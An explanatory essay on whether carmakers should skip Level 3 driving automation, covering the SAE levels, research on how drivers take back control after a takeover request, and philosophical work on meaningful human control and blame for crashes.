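# Skipping Level 3: the case for cars driven either wholly by a person or wholly by the machine

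## Levels of driving automation and the proposal to skip one

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a car continuously, not just for a moment in an emergency. Carmakers, regulators and journalists sort it into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a competent person could. The levels come from J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an engineers' association. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

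A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. Critics think people cannot do this safely and that it would be unfair to blame them for failing. They propose skipping Level 3 and building cars driven either by a person or by the machine, with no one expected to take over from the machine. Google, Ford and several other companies have at some point said they would skip Level 3.

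### Who steers, who watches and who is the fallback

Levels 2, 3 and 4 are defined by who steers, accelerates and brakes; who watches the road; and who is the fallback, dealing with the situation when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| | Level 2: partial automation | Level 3: conditional automation | Level 4: high automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers, accelerates and brakes | the system | the system | the system |
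| Watches the road | the driver | the system | the system |
| Is the fallback | the driver | the person in the driver's seat | the system |
| Role of that person | driver | driver on standby | passenger |

A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, and the driver does the rest. The system cannot recognise or respond to everything on the road, so the driver has to watch all the time, notice when it goes wrong and correct it at once, with or without a warning. SAE International defines the levels by the roles the manufacturer intended, regardless of how people use the system, so someone who spends the trip looking at a phone is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

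At Level 3 the system also watches the road, and the person need not supervise it. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user", or, more plainly, the driver on standby. When the system detects that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or that one of its parts has failed, it gives a takeover request ("request to intervene" in the standard), which signals that the person should promptly resume driving. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. The handover is the transfer of driving from the system to the person.

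SAE International compares being on standby to hearing a fire alarm or a telephone, which one can respond to without having listened for it. But a driver on standby must also react to obvious mechanical failures that may not trigger a request, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to the left. The car, however, is supposed to handle emergencies in traffic. In Brooke and Visnic's interview *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, published in SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained that it makes no sense to hand the driving to a person when both safety and time are critical. The car has to manage that situation first and turn over control afterwards.

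At Level 4, the system is its own fallback. When it cannot continue, it must bring the car without human help to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Depending on the fault and the road, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves if there is a free shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe stop without a person. In Wendling's example, the failure happens on a bridge with no shoulder, and the car needs the person to take over.

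All three levels apply only within the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system. The standard's term for these operating conditions is "operational design domain". One system may work only in slow motorway traffic and fair weather, another across a whole city. At Levels 3 and 4 the system must check these limits itself and not run outside them, whereas at Level 2 the driver must judge whether conditions are suitable. Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and count as Level 4, also have such limits. According to Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, the company suspended or restricted some operations in May 2026 after its cars met flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio. Only Level 5 has no such limits, and nobody can yet buy a Level 5 car.

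SAE International assigns levels to features, not whole cars, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. "A Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car whose Level 3 feature is switched on. In the standard, a higher number does not imply a better or later system. Airport shuttles that run on their own enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 car that copes with open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International does not prescribe the levels as stages, so skipping Level 3 does not omit a required step. The organization also takes no position on whether Level 3 is safe.

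### A motorway trip that meets roadworks

Suppose a commuter drives to the motorway and switches on the automated system for an hour's journey. Halfway along, a road crew has closed a lane since the morning, with cones and temporary yellow lines that run across the old white ones. No map shows these changes. Suppose also that the system's operating conditions require good lane markings and exclude roadworks, as in one of SAE International's examples.

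At Level 2 the commuter ought to see the first warning sign well before the cones, since watching the road is her job. She then takes the wheel and steers through. If her attention has drifted, the system may follow the old white line towards the cones without sounding an alarm.

At Level 3 she is answering emails, which the standard allows. When the car reaches the first muddled markings, it manages for a short while by using its map and following the vehicle ahead. Then the markings stay unreadable, and the takeover request sounds. The car drives on for some seconds, perhaps more slowly, while she must put the laptop away, look up, grasp that her lane is ending, find out where the cars beside her are, and take over. Experimenters have measured at length how long people need for this and how well they drive just afterwards. If she does not respond, the car may be able to make a controlled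 stop in its own lane with the hazard lights on, as a last resort. SAE International distinguishes this from a minimal risk condition and does not require makers to provide it. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) lists, among the scheme's well-known problems, the question of what should happen after an unanswered request and the lack of requirements for a safe transition between levels.

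A person in a Level 4 car can sleep while it drives. The car may still sound a chime to suggest that she drive the next stretch, and the chime might be identical to the one a Level 3 car uses for a request to intervene. SAE International does not call the Level 4 chime a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on her response. If she stays asleep, the car brings itself to a stop, on the hard shoulder if it can, and her trip is delayed. A driverless taxi may meet the same roadworks with nobody on board. In the standard's example, the taxi contacts a person at a distance, who gives it a new path around the works, and it then drives that path itself. This is remote assistance, which differs from remote driving, where the distant person would steer and brake.

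A car's level of automation determines only who has to cope when the system cannot, not how well the car handles roadworks. Another Level 3 system might have roadworks in its operating conditions, and that car would drive past them while the commuter went on with her emails. If she fails to respond when the system needs help, her trip is cut short at Level 4, but the car may crash at Level 3. Fernández Llorca describes the change of roles by saying that the system assists the driver at Levels 1 and 2, while the driver assists the system at Level 3.

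### What "dual-mode vehicle" means

The proposed alternative to Level 3 is usually called a "dual-mode vehicle", but engineers and philosophers use the term for different kinds of car.

SAE International defines a dual-mode vehicle as one that can make complete trips either in driverless operation, within its operating conditions if it has any, or with a person in the car at the controls. People may be on board during driverless operation so long as none of them is a driver or on standby. In the standard's example, an owner sends the car to the airport to collect the family, and it brings them home as passengers. Because the trips must be complete, the definition excludes a car that drives itself only in motorway jams. It also excludes one with a Level 4 motorway feature if a person must drive it to the slip road and away from the exit. SAE International classes both as "conventional vehicles",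 and concedes that the label may seem counterintuitive. In 2021 Wendling told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that the dual-mode vehicle was "still a hypothetical vehicle" which nobody had designed. The committee thought of it mainly as a Level 5 car, since a private car that could drive itself only inside a mapped zone might not find enough buyers.

Philosophers have used the term "dual-mode" much more broadly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, take Tesla's Autopilot as their standard example of a dual-mode driving system. They correctly class it as Level 2 and note that the driver must stay vigilant throughout. In this usage, a dual-mode vehicle is any car with both a manual and an automated mode, however much the person must still do in the automated mode.

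There is a stricter use in an earlier work by one of the same two authors. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, describes dual-mode vehicles in which the automated mode takes on steering, acceleration, braking, watching the surroundings and also "back up performance", which is to say the fallback. That mode may be confined to well-maintained, well-mapped and well-marked motorways. In SAE terms this is a conventional vehicle with a Level 4 motorway feature. (To add to the confusion, Santoni de Sio files it under "partial automation", which is the standard's name for Level 2.)

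From here on, "dual-mode vehicle" has this strict sense and means a car driven either by a person or by a system that also handles its own failures. The case against Level 3 needs the strict sense because the wide one also covers Level 2 cars, in which a person has to be the fallback every second. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path and the driver did not brake. The wide sense would count this as a crash of a dual-mode vehicle, although the Tesla was a Level 2 car. "Without fallback", as a description of the strict kind of car, can only mean without a human fallback, because a car with nobody on standby depends entirely on having its own.

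### The argument for skipping Level 3

Set out in steps, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Handover is unsafe by its nature. A person who has not been watching the road cannot reliably resume driving in the time that a car can give, and no better alarm, display or training will cure this.
2. A driver on standby lacks the control over the car that a person must have if others are to hold that person fairly responsible for a crash.
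3. A dual-mode vehicle has no driver on standby, and so avoids both faults.
4. Therefore carmakers should skip Level 3 and build dual-mode vehicles instead.

Santoni de Sio's white paper already contains much of the material for the premises. He warns that a driver who is willing to take over may still be unable to drive properly, having had too little time to regain awareness of the surroundings. He also borrows the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. It means control strong enough that people can fairly answer for what an automated system does. Someone who only presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but does not have such control. Later work splits the idea into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio also describes the remedy, a clear division of tasks in which a person is responsible while driving and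 the designers of the car and the road system are responsible while the car drives.

The first two premises are independent. Even if engineers made every handover safe, it could still be unfair to blame the person on standby for the rare crash, and a law that assigned blame in a way everyone accepted would not make anyone take over faster. The words "by its nature" are also important in the first premise. If handovers were unsafe only because present-day cars manage them badly, the natural conclusion would be to manage them better. Under the third premise, a person may still take over from the car, but safety no longer depends on it. For example, a person using a Level 4 motorway feature still takes over before the exit.

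The case for skipping Level 3 also assumes, though advocates do not always say so, that makers can build dual-mode vehicles and that these will not introduce faults as grave as the ones they remove. Someone could dislike Level 3 and still not conclude that it should be skipped. Fernández Llorca calls it a "perhaps necessary, but not desirable" step towards higher automation, and if it is necessary, makers cannot skip it.

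The argument for skipping Level 3 as it stands does not cover Level 2, because a Level 2 driver is not on standby. Yet Santoni de Sio objects to shared control because people trust such systems too much or too little, and so take over too late or when they should not. That objection applies at least as well to a Level 2 driver. If a car must always be driven either wholly by a person or wholly by the machine, Level 2 is ruled out too.

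## What happens when a car hands control back to its driver

The claim that Level 3 is inherently unsafe depends on what people can do in the seconds after a takeover request. Researchers have timed people's responses in well over a hundred experiments, mostly in driving simulators. On average, people brake, steer or press a button within about three seconds, but they take much longer to resume watching the road as a driver normally does. The experiments are too small to show how often someone fails to take over at all.

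### The steps of a handover and how each can fail

Before a car can hand over control, it has to detect that it is reaching a limit. *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge*, an Urgent Communications article, summarises a paper in which Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, describes several such limits. Faded lane lines, low sun or wet air can leave the cameras unable to locate the car. The car ahead may suddenly change lanes and reveal an obstacle. A laser scanner may register a floating plastic bag as something solid, making the car brake hard for nothing. When a system loses the lane lines, it can often detect the problem and alert the driver. The hidden obstacle may appear too late for an alert to help. The plastic bag may not trigger a takeover request, because the system has detected an obstacle and no fault in itself.

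Next the car has to get the person's attention. Someone reading can easily miss a light on the dashboard, and loud music or noise-cancelling headphones can drown out a chime. The wording of the message matters too. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's road tests for the Dutch research organisation TNO of a BMW 740d, a production car with a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. On a German motorway with roadworks ahead, the display showed that the feature was "ending soon", with no countdown. An audible alert and flashing lights followed. The driver happened to be watching the road and took over promptly. Van der Ploeg and colleagues think someone looking at a phone could have missed the first message, or assumed that "soon" meant as much as half a minute.

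The driver then looks up and moves their hands and feet back to the controls. Anyone holding a phone must first put it down. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to notice and understand the alert.

Even with hands on the wheel, the driver still has to work out what is going on, including where the other cars are and why the system is handing back control. A weak satellite signal or a degraded sensor can trigger a request to take over, and the BMW's manual also lists mobile phone reception, a dry road and enough washer fluid for the sensors among the conditions for using the feature. A driver could therefore look up at an ordinary queue of traffic and see nothing wrong.

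Last, the driver decides whether to brake, steer or accelerate, and then does it. Even this step can fail for reasons unrelated to reaction time. In another of the BMW tests, the jam cleared seconds after the driver had switched the feature on, and the car issued an immediate takeover request without advance warning. The traffic ahead was pulling away, so the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, with hands only lightly touching the wheel. The car did not respond, because in Level 3 mode it accepts the accelerator only when the driver is gripping the wheel, as the United Nations regulation for these systems requires. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could at least have given an audible message about the missing grip. Other test drivers, who did not urgently need a pedal, took the wheel first and had no trouble.

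If the driver does not respond, the BMW steps up its warnings and finally makes an emergency stop. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is a hazard because the next driver may run into it.

### How long people take to respond

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request to take over (or a critical event on the road) to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The mean of the experiments' 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds.

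Takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in the fastest group to 19.79 in the slowest, which had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Zhang and colleagues found that, across the whole set of experiments, people who had more time took longer. They draw on a distinction from research on ordinary braking between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they see a reason to. With time to spare, a sensible person checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. The average of 2.72 seconds is therefore a poor measure of how fast people can take over, and a low average is not obviously desirable.

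Some conditions change takeover time enough to matter for design. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. People took over one second faster the second time in an experiment than the first. In the few experiments that tested alert type or eye closure, people took over about 1.4 seconds faster after an alert with sound or vibration than after a purely visual one, and about 1.2 seconds slower if their eyes had been closed beforehand. Age made no clear difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

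In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, takeover times were 37 per cent longer when requests were urgent, and shorter in heavier traffic. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The two analyses may have classified urgency differently. In both analyses, people with a longer time budget took longer to respond.

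All these averages also leave out the worst failures, because a participant who never reacted had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues add that crashes come from the extreme end of the distribution, for example from a driver who has fallen asleep, and that they cannot tell from their analysis what time budget would be safe. Such experiments are also far too small to settle the matter. Even if each of the 4,556 participants had taken over once and nobody had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,500, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Drivers of a successful Level 3 model would go through that many handovers very quickly.

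Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage emergencies safely, but participants know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took over faster on the road than in a simulator, and others in which people got faster over several rides. Simulator studies may therefore make drivers look slower to take over than they are on the road.

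### How well people drive just afterwards

A driver who takes the wheel within two seconds may still drive badly for the next twenty. In the *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. The quick responses didn't necessarily cause the crashes, since people respond fastest when something is about to hit them, and crashes happen in those same situations. Still, a fast response shouldn't be taken as evidence of a safe takeover.

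Drivers' gaze and steering take longer to settle than their hands do. In an on-road study by Pipkorn and others (2024), cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, people took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. Times were longer still in an older simulator experiment by Merat and others (2014). According to Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, those drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to reach stable control. Hua and colleagues attribute the long times partly to the system switching off at moments drivers could not predict, so drivers might need less time in a car that gave good notice.

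Researchers have not agreed on how much warning a driver needs to take over safely. Hua and colleagues cite work suggesting that about 7 seconds may be acceptable and that drivers perform best with more than 10. Heinrich and others (2025) found 10 seconds adequate for a simple blockage on the road, but Kuehn and others (2017) argued that it may be too short for someone who has been reading or working on a tablet. Both could be right, since the time a person needs depends on the traffic and on what the person was doing. Hua and colleagues conclude that a system should adapt its timing to the driver and the road rather than use a single threshold.

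### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance in metres is the speed in km/h divided by 3.6, multiplied by the number of seconds. The table gives this distance for three speeds. The United Nations regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and since 2022 it has allowed up to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) reports the middle speed, 95 km/h, as a limit for the few Level 3 cars that may legally use public roads.

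| Time at constant speed | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average takeover time) | 45 m | 72 m | 98 m |
| 10 s (a common time budget) | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| 15 s (gaze back to normal, at the earliest) | 250 m | 396 m | 542 m |
| 40 s (stable control, at the slowest) | 667 m | 1,056 m | 1,444 m |

Critics of Level 3 can fairly point out that a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to recognise a fallen load from 361 metres away to give its driver 10 seconds' notice without slowing down. Roadworks on an up-to-date map are easier, because the car can warn the driver long before its sensors detect them.

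The system goes on driving over those 361 metres until the person takes over, and it can also brake. Braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared, which is well short of an emergency stop, a car going at 130 km/h stops in 217 metres, and one going at 60 km/h stops in 46. So when an obstacle appears too close for a handover, the car should deal with it alone, as Barbara Wendling of the SAE committee said it must.

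The distance after the takeover is more worrying. Suppose a driver at 130 km/h takes the wheel an average 2.72 seconds after the request, and the system then switches off. If her gaze takes 15 seconds from the request to return to normal, she drives another 443 metres without the system's help before she is watching the road properly. A generous time budget does not prevent this, because she gives up the rest of it when she takes the wheel. It would help more if the system kept assisting for a while after she took over.

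### Drivers who do not know which mode they are in

Reacting quickly doesn't help a driver who is wrong about what the car is doing. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, put 16 drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg in a Volvo that offered manual driving, Level 2 and what appeared to be Level 3. In the Level 3 mode, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car. This method, called a Wizard-of-Oz study, lets researchers observe how people use automation on real roads without having to build it first. The drive took about 45 minutes, with four takeover requests in each direction.

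All the participants understood the requests, but three were then unsure which mode they were in. Two had expected the car to return to the Level 2 assistance they had been using earlier, but it had gone to fully manual driving. A driver who believes the car is still keeping its lane may let it drift. This mistake would not show up in takeover times, because the driver did take over, possibly very fast.

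All three cases happened at a driver's first takeover request and with the same one of the two dashboard displays that Kim and colleagues tried. This suggests that practice and a better display would help, although three cases are too few to show it. Kim and colleagues are more pessimistic and see a fundamental limitation in any system that expects people to operate several modes and keep them apart. Five of their drivers also took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, where they had to keep them on. If Kim and colleagues are right, a dual-mode vehicle would still have this problem because it has two modes, but the problem should be smaller because the driver would only need to know whether the person or the machine is driving.

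Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight Dutch driving assessors whose job is to train examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a professional driver in front drove the car in real traffic jams. According to an earlier version of the paper, the assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without a request, for instance because the car had left too large a gap in front. They were allowed to look away from the road but generally kept watching it.

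It would be rash to expect the same of ordinary owners, because the participants were professional judges of driving on a single outing of about an hour. They also had to describe aloud what they noticed, which would keep anyone's eyes on the traffic, and the earlier version describes their primary task as monitoring the system. Still, Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that if using Level 3 well means scanning the road all the time, the driver is back to doing the Level 2 job and gets little of the freedom that the maker is selling.

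Safety engineers have tried to list systematically the many things that can go wrong between person and car. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats an accident as the result of missing, wrong or badly timed commands among people, software and machinery. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that Elizebeth and others (2025) applied it to an automated lane-keeping system, the type of Level 3 feature now on the market, and found 87 potentially unsafe control actions. The causes included software faults, the limits of sensors and drivers relying too much on the system. The figure is a count of possibilities, not a measure of how likely any of them is. Not all of them are failures of the person, so removing the driver on standby would not eliminate all 87.

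### The ironies of automation and the "unsafe valley"

Psychologists had described much of this before Level 3 cars existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied people in charge of automated industrial plants, published a paper called *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The person they regard as the unreliable part of the system therefore gets the hardest cases, and gets them after a long spell of having nothing to do. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, apply this work to cars and compare the driver to someone on a team of two whose teammate alone has received the instructions. That person may have to finish the job at any moment without notice, and is entirely at fault if the team fails.

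Canellas and Haga write mainly about Level 2, where the driver must watch the road for hours in case something happens. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at this. Level 3 removes that task, which is a real improvement, but drivers must still return to driving suddenly. As engineers improve a Level 3 system, it hands over less often, so its driver gets less practice at taking control. A driver who gets one takeover request a year will be close to a beginner every time, and beginners were a second slower in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled.

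Flemisch and colleagues (2017) illustrate this worry with a graph of safety against the amount of automation, which dips in the middle to form an "unsafe valley". A little assistance makes driving safer, and a car that needs no help at all could be safer still. In between, safety falls because the automation works well enough for the driver to stop paying attention but not well enough to do without the driver. Critics of Level 3 see the graph as an argument for going straight from assisted driving to full automation. But the graph is a conceptual sketch and was not fitted to crash data. Researchers would still have to measure how deep the valley is and whether Level 2 or Level 3 lies at the bottom.

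Donald Norman, a psychologist known for his work on design, disagreed in 1990 about the cause of the trouble. His paper's title blames "inappropriate feedback and interaction, not 'over-automation'". In one of his examples, an airliner's autopilot silently compensated for an engine that was losing power until it no longer could, and the crew faced a crisis they had not seen developing. A human co-pilot would have mentioned that the plane kept pulling to one side. On this view, a car that kept its driver informed could hand over safely, and the fault lies in how engineers have so far designed the communication between car and driver. Bainbridge's ironies support the words "by its nature" much better than Norman's diagnosis does.

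### What engineers could cure and what they could not

Researchers who think handover can be engineered propose several ways to improve it. Above all, Zhang and colleagues would give drivers enough time, through longer-range sensors and cars that warn one another by radio. They would also train drivers and, wherever an urgent request is possible, keep phones out of their hands and put films or e-mail on a mounted screen instead. They would not put much more effort into new kinds of alert, since a sound or a vibration already achieves most of what an alert can. Driver monitoring addresses other failures. According to Hua and colleagues, studies have documented people sleeping during automated driving or leaving the driver's seat, and Google's and Ford's own testers dozed off. The Level 3 systems of Mercedes-Benz and BMW use cameras to check that the driver is awake and in position.

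| Failure | Possible cure | What the cure leaves over |
|---|---|---|
| The driver misses the alert | Sound and vibration as well as light | Headphones, very deep sleep |
| The driver's hands are full | Mounted screens, no handheld devices | Food, bags, children |
| The driver is asleep or out of the seat | Cameras that check eyes and posture | A driver who is awake but lost in thought |
| The driver mistakes the mode | The same mode after every handover, practice | First-time users, borrowed cars |
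| The driver has too little time | Maps, longer-range sensors, slowing down early | Events that give no notice |
| The system does not notice its own fault | None of the above | The whole problem |

Another approach is to make the handover gradual. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested one such scheme on 32 drivers in a simulator. After the takeover request, the car gave equal weight to the driver's steering and braking and to those of a model based on an experienced driver. The car ahead braked hard, either at the moment of the request or one second later. The researchers measured how close the two cars came to colliding, in seconds. The margin was larger with shared control in both situations, and in the more urgent one 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than a fifth of a second.

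However, the averages hide some bad results. Several drivers crashed in the urgent situation while sharing control, and results there varied more from driver to driver than they did with a plain handover. One driver who did worse also reported a much higher mental workload. Participants were told to monitor the road, which a driver on standby need not do, so the test was too easy in that respect. It was also too hard, because a proper Level 3 system should itself brake for the car ahead. Zhou and colleagues recommend training drivers to use shared control, so a scheme meant to make handover easier would also give them more to learn.

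Nothing on this list helps when the system does not detect a problem. If it fails to detect a lorry across the road, it will not alert the driver, so an extra 30 seconds in the time budget makes no difference. At Level 3 the driver may well be reading at the time, with the manufacturer's permission. This is probably the most frightening way for an automated car to fail, and critics are right that no improvement to the handover will fix it.

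The risk that a Level 3 car will fail to see a lorry is a weak reason to prefer a dual-mode vehicle. A dual-mode car that fails to see the lorry will hit it too, and its passengers have no duty even to stay awake, whereas a driver on standby might glance up at the right moment. Better sensing protects people in both cars, with several sensors that can catch one another's mistakes. An advocate of dual-mode vehicles can answer that engineers who cannot call on a human will have to build that sensing, while a Level 3 maker may be tempted to rely on the driver. But that argument concerns the makers' incentives and does not show that handover is unsafe.

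### Is handover unsafe by its nature?

Some handovers will surely always fail, whatever engineers do, because drivers faint, panic and misread situations. A camera that tracks drivers' eyes cannot detect whether they have understood what they see. But some manual driving will always fail for the same reasons, and few people conclude from this that nobody should drive.

To justify skipping Level 3, critics must show that handovers will fail often enough to make these cars more dangerous than the alternatives. The rate of crashes from failed handovers is the product of three quantities, namely the number of takeover requests per kilometre, the share of requests that the driver misses or botches, and the share of those failures that end in a crash. The experiments deal almost entirely with the second, and they measure it poorly at the rare extremes. They do give good reason to think that a person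 who has been reading cannot reliably take over within two or three seconds and drive well straight away. Given ten seconds and a simple situation, most people manage, but nobody knows how many fail.

Lowering one of the first two quantities may also raise the other, as Bainbridge would have predicted, because drivers who rarely have to take over get little practice. The third is more promising, because makers can lower it without changing anything about the driver, by building a car that pulls over safely when the driver doesn't respond. In slow traffic even a stop in the lane may do little harm, but on a fast open motorway the car needs a free shoulder it can reach. The better a car becomes at this, the less it needs the driver on standby, and a car that can always do it within its operating conditions is by definition at Level 4. Engineers can therefore make handover much safer, but they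 can only eliminate the risk of a failed handover by building a car that doesn't depend on the driver taking over.

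## Whether a driver on standby can be held responsible

When a crash follows a failed handover at Level 3, someone has to be held responsible. Critics think the driver on standby, though the obvious candidate, has too little control over the car to deserve the blame.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Culpability means deserving blame for a harm, and active responsibility means being able to meet one's obligations before any harm occurs. The other two are kinds of accountability, one for anybody who has to explain what a system did and one for public officials. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible, although it seems somebody should be. The dispute about Level 3 mostly concerns the driver's culpability. Paying for the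 damage is a separate matter, since insurers and employers routinely pay for harm that was not their fault.

### The two conditions for meaningful human control

Many diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons agreed that people should keep meaningful human control, but they lacked a detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, using the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail the first requirement, because they can see excellent reasons to go outside and help someone but still be unable to go. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fail the second, because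 the reasons are somebody else's. The paper extends both requirements from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

Tracking is the condition that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. The system must be one that would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. In one of their examples, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it did so by looking for snow in the background. It was tracking the snow, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that slows down at roadworks only because the lorry in front has slowed down is not tracking the roadworks.

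Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

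Neither condition requires anyone to hold a steering wheel, so a car could be under meaningful human control with nobody driving it. Holding the wheel also isn't enough to give a person such control. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order the possible reasons by how close they are to what the car does. A driver's intention to brake now is very close, her plan to be home by six is further away, and the aims of the people who write traffic law are further still. These reasons can conflict. If she is late and wants to ignore a stop sign, the car should stop anyway, tracking the lawmakers' reasons rather than hers.

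### Before, during and after a takeover request

The commuter whose Level 3 car meets roadworks passes through several stages, and the two conditions fare differently in each.

While she answers emails and the road is clear, tracking holds as long as the car recognises what matters. It keeps its distance and obeys the speed limit, which serves both her wish to arrive and everyone's wish to avoid a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that road authorities can help by changing the surroundings instead of the car, for instance by building separate lanes to keep automated cars away from cyclists. Restricting the car's operating conditions has the same effect. If the car fails to detect an obstacle, tracking fails at both Level 3 and Level 4.

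Tracing is already weaker at this stage if responsibility can be traced only to the commuter. She needs a general grasp of what the car can and cannot do, though she need not know what it is detecting at each moment. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that buyers understood the driver assistance in their cars. Some doubted that training could fix this.

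When the takeover request sounds, the car keeps driving and still responds to its designers' reasons. The commuter's reasons now matter too, but they have no effect until she uses the controls in a way the car accepts. The BMW test driver had a good reason to speed up, but flooring the accelerator had no effect because the car was following the regulators' rule about gripping the wheel. Whether tracking failed depends on whether the driver's reason or the regulators' should have prevailed.

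Tracing to the driver is weakest in the seconds after the car signals her to take over. She knows that others will blame her if she does not respond, but she may not yet know why the car is handing over control or what is beside it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count practical skill as part of understanding a system, so remembering the owner's manual correctly would not be enough.

Tracking requires that the car respond to the driver's reasons and that her beliefs respond to the world. Once she has taken over, the car responds to her steering and pedals, but it can take her 15 seconds or more to resume watching the road normally. Until then, if a van were in her blind spot, she might not believe it was there. She looks like an ordinary driver to anyone outside the car, but the beliefs about the road that guide her steering may be wrong.

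| Stage | Tracking | Tracing to the driver | Tracing to someone at the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Holds while the car recognises what matters | Weak, unless she knows the car's limits | Can hold |
| Between request and takeover | Holds for the car's own driving, but not yet for her reasons | Fails if she has too little time to understand | Can hold |
| Just after takeover | The car obeys her, but her beliefs may be out of date | Partial, and improving | Doubtful, since the system is off |
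| Once she is watching the road normally | Holds | Holds | Not needed |

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) reached a bleaker verdict in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, which applied the conditions to three crashes. The first was the 2016 Tesla crash with the lorry. The other two happened in 2018, when another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's system detected her six seconds before impact and calculated at 1.3 seconds that the car had to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the test driver. Calvert and colleagues found that tracking failed in all three cases because the cars did not avoid what they hit. Tracing failed both for the drivers, who could not do the monitoring expected of them, and for the designers, who knew the limits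 of their systems but used disclaimers to avoid responsibility.

They extend this conclusion to Levels 1 to 3, which is a stretch. The two Teslas were at Level 2, and the Uber car had a test driver whose job was to watch the road, so none of the three people was on standby. Calvert and colleagues list the driver as monitoring the road at Level 3, but in the SAE standard the system does this. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), which reports a workshop of 11 experts from research, industry and government, also describes the Level 3 driver as someone who must stay vigilant at all times. The experts agreed that expecting such a driver to intervene was unrealistic and potentially dangerous. They may well be right, but staying vigilant at all times is a harder job than the one the standard gives the driver.

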